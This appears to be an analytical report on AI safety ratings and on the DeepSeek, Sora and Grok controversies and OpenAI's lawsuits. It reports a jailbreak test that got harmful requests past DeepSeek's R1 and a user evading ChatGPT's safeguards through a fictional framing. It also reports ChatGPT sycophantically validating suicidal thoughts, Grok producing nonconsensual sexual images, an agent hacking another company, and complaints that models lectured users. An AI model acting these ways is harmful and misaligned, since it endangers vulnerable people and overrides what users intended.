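Small changes in the letter grades don't mean much. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and the areas counted equally, raising three of those 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at C+. Meta rose to D+ by an equally narrow margin. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom five is far too large for a few changed grades to explain.

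Anthropic's overall grade didn't change after it dropped the pause pledge, but the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous limit. Some had done so by making those promises depend on competitors. The institute advised Anthropic to reverse the February change, Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding", and OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety advisory group.

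The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. This criticism concerned military work Anthropic had agreed to do, although much of the public was hearing that year that the company had said no to the Pentagon.

There are reasonable objections to the Index. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the reviewers, some of whom are also campaigners. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel that thinks nobody knows how to control superhuman AI will fail almost every company on existential safety, whatever the companies do. This affects the grades more than the ranking, since the same people graded every company.

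The Index also rewards disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and reviewers have less to credit in the other areas when a company is secretive. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs. A business choosing a model would need to test it for its own purposes.

OpenAI ranked first on the White House commitments, while Anthropic ranked first in the Index. The two assessments measured different things about a year apart, so both results can be right, and a company could truthfully advertise whichever one favored it.

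### Do grades reach the public or change conduct?

The press covers the grades widely, but mostly as bad news about the whole industry. In its coverage of the December edition, The Independent reported that most AI companies were failing to manage catastrophic risks, while Kulp (2025) focused on the worst performers in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments. Someone who read only the headlines would learn that AI companies are unsafe, which most people already believed, but might not learn which company was safest.

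Public trust roughly follows the Index among people with an opinion. In Morning Consult's spring data, they trusted Gemini most, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The Index order differs only in placing Google third. But five companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the resemblance mostly disappears among all adults, whose net trust in Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta is almost identical. People also had other reasons to distrust Meta and DeepSeek long before anyone graded them.

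It's also difficult to show that a poor grade has made a company behave better. Meta looks like the most promising example. It got a D in December and had published a more detailed safety framework by the next edition, in which it rose two places. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. California, New York and the EU have begun requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish such documents, so Meta would have needed one whatever its grade.

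Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had less reason to worry about those laws, all got poor grades in December, and none had published a full safety framework by the following summer. That suggests the laws mattered more than the grades. Mistral fits this explanation less well, because it is based in the EU and still lacked a full framework, but it hadn't received a grade before July.

A company can also respond to a bad grade by answering the institute's questionnaire, which takes little effort and gives the reviewers evidence on matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Answering can raise the company's grade even if its practices stay the same, so it would be weak evidence of reform.

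Anthropic is a more direct test because the institute asked it for one specific change. Nearly five months later, Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026), and the company had not restored the pause pledge. The six-week delay was closer in spirit to what the reviewers wanted, but Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own choice, and it left the company free not to delay next time.

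### Independent audits as a remedy

Every assessment so far relies on what companies choose to reveal. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check a company's safety claims against it. They describe four levels of auditing, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

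An auditor with that access could have checked whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were on for contractors, and could credit a company for good security without publishing the details. Anthropic's own outside review is narrower. It is mandatory only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The policy does set sensible rules for reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements.

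Anthropic argues that there are no well-established organisations to do this work. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them by committing to use them. An auditor that depends on a few AI companies for its income also has a reason to go easy on them. Some of Brundage's colleagues assess AI companies for a living and could gain from demand for this work, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

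*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, sets out principles for legislation. Nolan reports that they include mandatory independent audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. If lawmakers required them, audits could also make Anthropic's remaining promises to delay more meaningful. Anthropic currently has no more access to its competitors than the public has to Anthropic, and those promises depend on strong evidence about how capable and careful its competitors are.

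## The popularity of DeepSeek, Sora and Grok despite safety concerns

DeepSeek and xAI both got an F in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, yet millions of people had chosen to use each company's chatbot. OpenAI's Sora video app also topped the App Store while actors and film studios were objecting to it. There is little sign that users punished any of the three apps for poor safety, at least at first, and most of the changes the companies made followed pressure from governments or from people with legal claims.

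### DeepSeek and the government bans

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and by January 27 its free app ranked first in Apple's US App Store. Early coverage was mostly about money. DeepSeek seemed to have matched American models at a much lower cost, and alarmed investors sold enough Nvidia stock to cut the company's market value by almost $600 billion in a day.

DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Its chatbot avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. On January 29 the security firm Wiz reported that DeepSeek had left a database of chat histories open to anyone on the internet. Two days later, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test that used an automated method to try to get 50 harmful requests past R1's safeguards. R1 blocked none of them. The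 same method worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1, but only 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview. The DeepSeek app had already reached first place before either report came out.

Governments quickly restricted DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data on January 30. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices. Texas, New York and Virginia did the same for state employees, but the American public could still use it. DeepSeek conceded the most to South Korea's privacy regulator. It suspended new downloads there in February and restored them in April, after revising its privacy policy.

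These measures mainly addressed the risk of data going to China and did little about R1's weak safeguards. A Texan business can download R1 and run it on its own servers, which keeps its data out of China but leaves the model just as easy to misuse.

Few Americans still use DeepSeek. In a survey from early March 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that 1% of US adults had used it in the past week, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Edison Research's mid-May estimate was a little higher, but far below the share of voters who had heard of DeepSeek. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Claude has passed DeepSeek in traffic, but that may reflect Claude's growth more than any decline at DeepSeek.

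DeepSeek's American audience might have been small even without the bans and bad publicity. Another Chinese chatbot, Kimi, had a similar surge in the summer of 2026 and lost it within weeks. Apptopia (2026), which compared Kimi's arrival to DeepSeek's, found that Kimi briefly passed Grok in daily downloads after a new model came out on July 16. Apptopia's September brief described Kimi's numbers as having "dwindled back to irrelevance". People download a chatbot that is in the news, try it, and go back to the one they had. The comparison is imperfect because Kimi's maker ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch.

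DeepSeek's audience in China also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to Western safety concerns. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, a monthly review of Chinese apps for the Beijing News, report that DeepSeek had 139 million monthly users there in July 2026, 15.9% fewer than in June. Of the 20 largest AI apps, 13 shrank that month.

### Sora's short run

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025. Users described a scene, received a short realistic video, and shared it in a feed like TikTok's. New users needed an invitation, but Appfigures estimated that the app was downloaded 100,000 times on its first day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). The app later passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that it reached the top of the US App Store.

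The complaints about Sora were about who appeared in its videos. OpenAI let living people decide whether others could use their faces, but this consent system didn't cover the dead, and users made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Users also copied the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his permission. Sora could show film studios' characters unless the studios opted out.

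OpenAI changed these rules within three weeks. On October 3 Sam Altman promised rights holders more control, closer to an opt-in system. In mid-October the company paused videos of King at his estate's request, and on October 20 it announced stronger protections for voices and likenesses in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The objectors could credibly threaten to sue, and the studios also owned characters that OpenAI wanted to license. Disney agreed to a licence in December. According to the announcement, quoted by VentureBeat, Disney+ would show a selection of fans' Sora videos.

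By January 2026 the Sora app had fallen out of the App Store's top 100, and on March 24 OpenAI said it would close the app. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives April 26 as the closing date for the app and September 24 for the service that let other developers use the model. OpenAI's deal with Disney also ended.

OpenAI told Engadget that it was closing Sora because demand for computing power was growing, and that the Sora team would work on simulations for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) likewise reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power while OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business products. OpenAI obviously would not want to be seen as retreating from a scandal, but its explanation is believable because the app was expensive and its audience was shrinking. Readers of the press coverage could still easily have concluded that OpenAI closed Sora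 because of deepfakes. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), for example, mentions "deepfake concerns" in its full headline.

The safety complaints may still have contributed indirectly to Sora's decline. Videos of famous characters were a large part of what made Sora fun, and OpenAI restricted them just after the app reached first place. The novelty was also wearing off, and no published data separate that effect from the effect of the restrictions.

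Closing the Sora app did little for the people it had harmed, since copies of a fake video can circulate long after the tool that made it has gone. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026), as summarised by a business and human rights organisation, reports the closure and civil society groups' complaint that victims had no redress.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of December 25. Of the images the group examined, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly, 2026). Some of Grok's images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse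 images at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated that figure from a sample, so it is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

Vergnolle, who wants tougher enforcement of EU law, describes serious failings in xAI's preparations. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". xAI had also advertised Grok's looser limits, including a "spicy" mode for making videos, so many of its customers presumably didn't expect much restraint.

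Regulators responded within about two weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12. By then, X had limited image requests on the platform to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X then said Grok would stop undressing images of real people in places where that is illegal. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept investigating, and that Britain's data protection regulator opened its own case. The European Commission opened an investigation later in January.

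Reuters found that, despite the new restrictions, Grok still produced sexualised images when prompted, even if the user said that the person shown hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

The formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on October 14, nine months after it began, though the regulator had started deciding whether X had broken the law. In the meantime, X had tightened its age checks, and Ofcom disclosed further restrictions on Grok. Before making a final decision against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional one and let the company respond. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images, because the Online Safety Act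 didn't cover images made that way.

The EU's investigation was also unresolved in early December 2026, when a new European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or just had to enforce the one it had. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but over other matters, including misleading blue checkmarks. That fine has become a diplomatic dispute, and Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's court challenge.

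### What happened to Grok's audience

Grok had its best month yet during the scandal. The table shows its share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the US, using figures from Apptopia's monthly briefs.

| Month | Grok's share | Meta AI included in the total? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 12% | No |
| December 2025 | 12% | No |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | No |
| February 2026 | over 15% | No |
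| May 2026 | 10.6% | Yes |
| June 2026 | 8.7% | Yes |

In Apptopia's figures, Grok had the same share in December as in August and gained three points in January, although Apptopia wrote in March that Grok had gained share "steadily" since August. Reuters published slightly different Apptopia figures, a rise from 14% to 17.8%, perhaps because they covered a different set of apps. The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, said the increase "bodes well" for xAI.

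The scandal may have helped Grok, since news stories about what its image tool could do also advertised it to some readers. But xAI was improving and promoting Grok anyway, and one month of overlap isn't enough to tell which mattered. The figures do rule out a large boycott in the first two months. Grok's churn fell by seven percentage points between August and February, to about 36%, and the average daily user's time in the app rose from under 14 minutes to nearly 22. In Ipsos's March survey, 5% of adults had used Grok in the past week, more than had used Claude, which had just been first in the App Store.

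xAI's parent company had good numbers to show investors as well. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) reports that monthly users of Grok's features grew from 89 million at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later. "Features" may cover a lot of people who only use Grok inside X and never open the app.

Apptopia's July brief found that Grok's daily US users had fallen 28.2% since April. Grok's share of daily users also fell between February and June, and the addition of Meta AI to the comparison explains only part of that drop. Meta AI had 17.7% of daily users in August. Even if it had the same share in June, excluding it would raise Grok's June share only from 8.7% to about 10.6%, still well below February's.

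Grok recovered slightly in August, when xAI released Grok 4.6. US downloads rose 16.6% to 1.9 million, and daily users rose 1.9%, the first monthly increase since February. Daily use of the other leading apps fell that month, so Grok's share probably rose a little. But its users spent 13.5% less time in the app. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) described Grok as having stalled after a strong start to the year.

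### Who had the power to change the apps

Users had the least effect, partly because they often weren't the ones being harmed. A woman shown in a Grok image may never have used the app, and the man who asked for the image got what he wanted. DeepSeek's users did risk their own data, but they couldn't see what happened to it. In the February 2026 backlash against ChatGPT, by contrast, people had a specific decision to object to and an obvious rival to switch to, and Trump was involved.

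Apple and Google could have done more than anyone else, and faster, by removing an app from their stores. Three Democratic senators asked them in January to remove X and Grok, but both apps stayed. The companies may have pressed xAI privately, for example by threatening to reject an update, and outsiders wouldn't necessarily know. DeepSeek and Sora both reached the top of Apple's chart while people were complaining about them, so the top spot is not an endorsement of an app's safety.

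Advertisers had some leverage over X, but none over DeepSeek or Sora, which didn't sell ads. But many had already left X after Musk bought it in 2022 (Sternstein, 2026), so those who remained in 2026 were probably the hardest to offend. In *Charts of the Week*, Sternstein also uses Sensor Tower data to argue that X has had a resurgence, though he writes for Andreessen Horowitz, which helped finance Musk's purchase.

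Legal pressure is the remaining explanation for the companies' changes. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy while it was shut out of South Korea's app stores. X announced its main restrictions within days of Ofcom's investigation and the two Asian bans, and at least some of them applied only where the images were illegal. A company worried mostly about its reputation would have had little reason to limit restrictions to those places. The press deserves some credit, since regulators were reacting to what journalists and researchers had found.

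It took objectors with lawyers to get OpenAI to change Sora, but no regulator had to step in. King's estate got a response within weeks. Most of the women and children in Grok's images had no estate, union or studio to represent them, and xAI wasn't hoping to license anything from them. Some people have since sued. Vergnolle cites claims, not yet decided by the courts, that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails" and trained Grok on child abuse material.

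### Was slower growth the real penalty?

One could argue that the market did penalize these companies over safety, but only later. Grok's audience shrank from March, and most Americans never came to use DeepSeek or Sora every day. A bad reputation might reduce use slowly, by making people a little less willing to try an app or recommend it.

The timing makes this unlikely to be the main explanation for Grok's loss of users. Angry users usually delete an app within days, as ChatGPT's did in February, but Grok's daily users were still increasing a month after the worst coverage. Apps also lose market share without any scandal. Perplexity, an AI search app, fell from about 6% of daily US users in October 2025 to under 2% in February 2026. But overall chatbot use was growing until May, so a general slump doesn't explain why Grok began losing users in March.

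I'd expect the restrictions themselves to be part of the answer, but that is only a guess from the pattern.

Apptopia found that heavy users made up a growing proportion of Grok's audience as the total fell, so casual users were leaving. People who had come in January to play with the image tool would have been casual users, and X restricted that tool the same month. Sora may have lost users similarly after OpenAI limited the use of famous characters. If so, the companies lost users because they made their products safer, which is the opposite of a penalty for poor safety.

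Better data could separate these explanations. Women were the main targets of Grok's images, so if disgust drove users away, women should have left faster than men. If the restrictions drove users away, the losses should be concentrated among those who had used the image tool. xAI could check both predictions in its own records. Outsiders would need daily uninstall figures for January, broken down by sex, and a comparison with countries where the story got little coverage.

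Lost business customers are even harder to detect. In March, Ipsos found that 1% of US adults had a Grok subscription through an employer or school, the same as for Claude and far below Microsoft Copilot's 10%. A single survey taken after the scandal can't show whether Grok had lost any of these users, and companies that decided against buying Grok don't appear in any survey. DeepSeek did lose government users, because governments banned it. Disney signed its deal with OpenAI two months after the complaints about Sora and lost it only when OpenAI closed the app, so it is a poor example of a customer put off by safety problems.

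A fine would be much easier to trace to the scandal than a change in user numbers would be. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the European Commission up to 6%, but by early December 2026 neither had fined X over Grok.

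## OpenAI's growth through safety resignations and lawsuits

Between November 2023 and October 2026, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, the two leaders of its best-known safety team left, and nine states and dozens of private plaintiffs sued the company. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to about 900 million by early 2026. Critics got OpenAI to change some of its practices, but users played little part in those changes and at times wanted fewer safeguards.

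### The removal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board.

Altman's quarrel with OpenAI's board was partly about how to talk about safety. While she was an OpenAI director, Helen Toner co-wrote a CSET brief on costly signals that compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic, which had delayed releasing Claude. The New York Times reported that Altman reprimanded her for the brief a few weeks before the board fired him.

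Much of the press described Altman's firing as a fight between caution and speed. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In May 2024, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the breakdown in trust may have been partly about safety.

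The affair had no visible lasting effect on user numbers. Altman had announced 100 million weekly users 11 days before his removal, and OpenAI reported 200 million the following August. OpenAI published these figures too rarely for them to show a dip of a week or two.

### The 2024 resignations

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, left in May 2024, as did Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

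OpenAI's pledge gave it four years to use the computing power. That deadline hadn't passed when the team's leaders left, but the team meant to receive the computing power no longer existed.

The same week, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologised the next day and said he hadn't known about the clause, though Vox later published company documents that had similar terms and his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI was releasing former employees from the agreements.

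OpenAI's decision to give up the agreements was one of the fastest policy changes by any AI company after bad press, and it happened without a regulator or a boycott forcing it. OpenAI was competing for researchers, who could easily see themselves in Kokotajlo's position. It also had little to lose, since the agreements brought in no revenue.

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster and more conversational model, on May 13, the day before it announced Sutskever's departure. Appfigures estimated that the ChatGPT app earned about $900,000 on May 14, nearly double its daily average. Users were paying attention to the new model rather than the resignation because the model immediately changed what the app could do.

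The unmet pledge caused OpenAI more trouble later. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states suing the company in October 2026 cited the pledge as part of a façade of safety. The states also used whistleblowers' warnings to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers of its products.

### The Raine case and later private suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says they allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they also claim Altman moved up GPT-4o's release to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible".

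OpenAI responded that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years, had consulted a suicide forum, and had got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the family's complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

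ChatGPT could have recommended a hotline a hundred times and still given dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the suit, describes nearly the same failure. It admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first and break OpenAI's rules many messages later.

More families soon went to court. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists seven suits that two advocacy groups filed in California in November 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge was coordinating 13 cases by February 2026. There were 33 by December.

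A separate group of suits concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". The company closed the account but didn't tell the police. Altman apologised to the town in April, the week before the first families sued.

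In September, 30 more plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI's safety team had wanted to alert the police and that the executives in charge of public relations overruled it. They made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that the executive they named had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's concern for its reputation made it less safe. A warning to the police would have drawn attention to what people were using ChatGPT for, while saying nothing would probably have gone unnoticed unless something terrible happened.

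### Did publicity or litigation produce the safeguards?

OpenAI introduced some safeguards before anyone had sued it over a death, and others soon after a lawsuit.

| Safeguard | Date | What had happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users | Late April 2025 | Users complained publicly |
| Reminders to take breaks | August 4, 2025 | The press reported cases of delusion and dependence |
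| Promise of parental controls | August 26, 2025 | The Raines sued the same day |
| One-month deadline for parental controls; plan to send sensitive chats to more careful models | September 2, 2025 | A week of coverage of the Raine suit |
| Default model that handles distress better | October 3, 2025 | The Raine suit, five weeks earlier |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 18, 2026 | Florida sued and other states began investigating, both in June |

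The first two changes show that publicity can be enough to make the company act. OpenAI announced the break reminders in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), where it also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The reminders were modest, though. They asked whether it was a good time for a break, and one of the two buttons read "Keep chatting".

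The Raine suit probably sped up the parental controls, but OpenAI may have introduced them eventually anyway. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says the company had begun building family features earlier that year. OpenAI had also planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but brought the announcement forward because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The Raines had asked the court to order parental controls and age verification. OpenAI later introduced parental controls and a system that estimates users' ages, which suggests that the family's demands influenced it. But the suit was also front-page news, so the effects of the legal threat and the publicity are impossible to separate.

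Only OpenAI's own tests show how well the October model worked. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. The Decoder reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% on suicide, the subject of most of the lawsuits over deaths, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependency. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so ChatGPT presumably fails less often in ordinary use.

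ChatGPT for Teens goes further than the earlier measures. OpenAI automatically moves anyone it estimates to be under 18 to this version. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the teen version restricts content about suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual subjects. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the protections didn't work as intended.

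### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, mainly under a state law against deceptive business practices. Such laws let a state use a company's safety promises against it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents, then argues that the product was dangerous and the company knew it.

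These suits could turn safety promises into costly signals, in CSET's sense, by penalizing companies that break them. They could also lead companies to promise less, since a company that never claims its chatbot is safe for children is harder to sue for deception. But Florida also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on what the company advertised.

Parts of Florida's case have little to do with safety. The state objects to advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a farm and a tamale business because they don't mention its mistakes. It also cites a study that found errors in about 45% of answers about the news, but that figure covers several companies' chatbots.

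Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan suicide or violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They also blame the company for AI agents that acted against their users' intentions, including one that hacked into another AI company in July. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and that some also want to restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values.

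OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry rather than one company. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens. That might limit what a court orders OpenAI to change, but it doesn't address the claim that the company misled people earlier.

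*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Florida's is too. But Republican voters rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did in the Harris poll, so the attorneys general evidently weren't just following their voters' opinion of the company. Protecting children is popular with both parties, and the states had a recent model in their suits against Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August.

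In the private cases, the courts have yet to settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers it a service, which would protect the company from the stricter law on defective products. The families say that decisions such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate are design defects.

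### Why ChatGPT kept growing

According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users in mid-2026, 62% more than a year earlier. It gained roughly 380 million users in that year, which began just before the Raine suit. Claude's users grew by 640% and Meta AI's by 973%, which helps explain why ChatGPT's share of the market fell below half even as its audience grew.

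Low awareness best explains why the disputes of 2023 and 2024 had so little effect. People know ChatGPT much better than they know OpenAI. In March 2026, about a quarter of registered voters still hadn't heard of the company, and few users probably knew what the Superalignment team was.

The lawsuits are easier to understand, but most users have not experienced the harm themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The other 99.85% could reasonably feel that ChatGPT was working well. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, told reporters that the family had never worried about the chatbot. He is suing OpenAI, so saying that nobody warned them helps his case. But his son died eight months after the Raine suit made headlines, and many other parents had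 probably missed it too.

Free access made ChatGPT easy to start using and weakens any boycott, because someone who never paid has no subscription to cancel. But Gemini and Claude have free versions too, so price doesn't explain why people stayed. Habit is probably a bigger reason. Since 2024 ChatGPT has been able to remember details from earlier conversations, and a user who switches has to start again or transfer those details.

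Product quality also mattered, as the jump in revenue after GPT-4o's release suggests. Sensor Tower's Abe Yousef attributed the growth of ChatGPT's rivals to better models and more positive market sentiment. Some of ChatGPT's lost share could therefore be due to its reputation, and ChatGPT might have grown even faster without the scandals.

Growth also leads to criticism. Even if every chatbot were equally dangerous, one with half the users would face about half the lawsuits, and probably more, because lawyers prefer to sue companies with money and journalists prefer to cover companies that readers recognise. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that tracks copyright cases, suggests that OpenAI attracts so many copyright suits because it led the industry early, and perhaps because people dislike Altman. The number of suits is therefore only weak evidence that ChatGPT is less safe than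 its rivals.

### Users who wanted fewer safeguards

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warmth and protested online. Within about a day, Altman said paying customers would get it back.

By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. But the company restored GPT-4o for people who wanted it, and less than three weeks later the Raines sued over that model. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide* (2025), they said OpenAI had known that the model's imitation of empathy and "sycophantic level of validation" would endanger vulnerable users; these were close to the qualities its admirers had missed.

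Users objected to later safeguards too. When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to more careful models that September, some paying customers complained that they weren't getting the model they had chosen. In October Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people without such problems, and he promised to relax the restrictions. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

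By then other users were complaining that newer models lectured them. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes posts on Reddit and developer forums from people who asked for code and "got an ethics lecture", and who found GPT-5.2 long-winded and overcautious. The evidence is anecdotal, and the article also lists political reasons for the QuitGPT boycott. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "screwed up", but he was referring to the quality of the model's writing, not its caution.

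### Safeguards that users notice

Even a good safeguard will annoy many more people than it helps if the danger is rare. In an invented example, 100 million people use a chatbot in a week, and 100,000 of them are at risk of harming themselves. A safeguard detects 90% of the people at risk but interrupts 2% of everyone else. It reaches 90,000 people who may need help and about 2 million who don't, or about 22 unnecessary interruptions for each useful one.

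The 2 million know that the chatbot misjudged them, and some will complain or switch. Some of the 90,000 may be grateful, but others will never know that the conversation could have gone worse, and the press can't report a death that didn't happen. The company can annoy fewer people by making the safeguard more accurate. If the safeguard interrupted only 0.1% of the people who weren't at risk, it would make about one unnecessary interruption for each useful one.

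A company can also add safeguards that users don't notice. In 2026 OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT short summaries of warning signs from earlier in a user's conversations. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others, and that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. The summaries therefore neither lost OpenAI goodwill in ordinary chats nor could gain it any, and a competitor could skip the work without its customers noticing.

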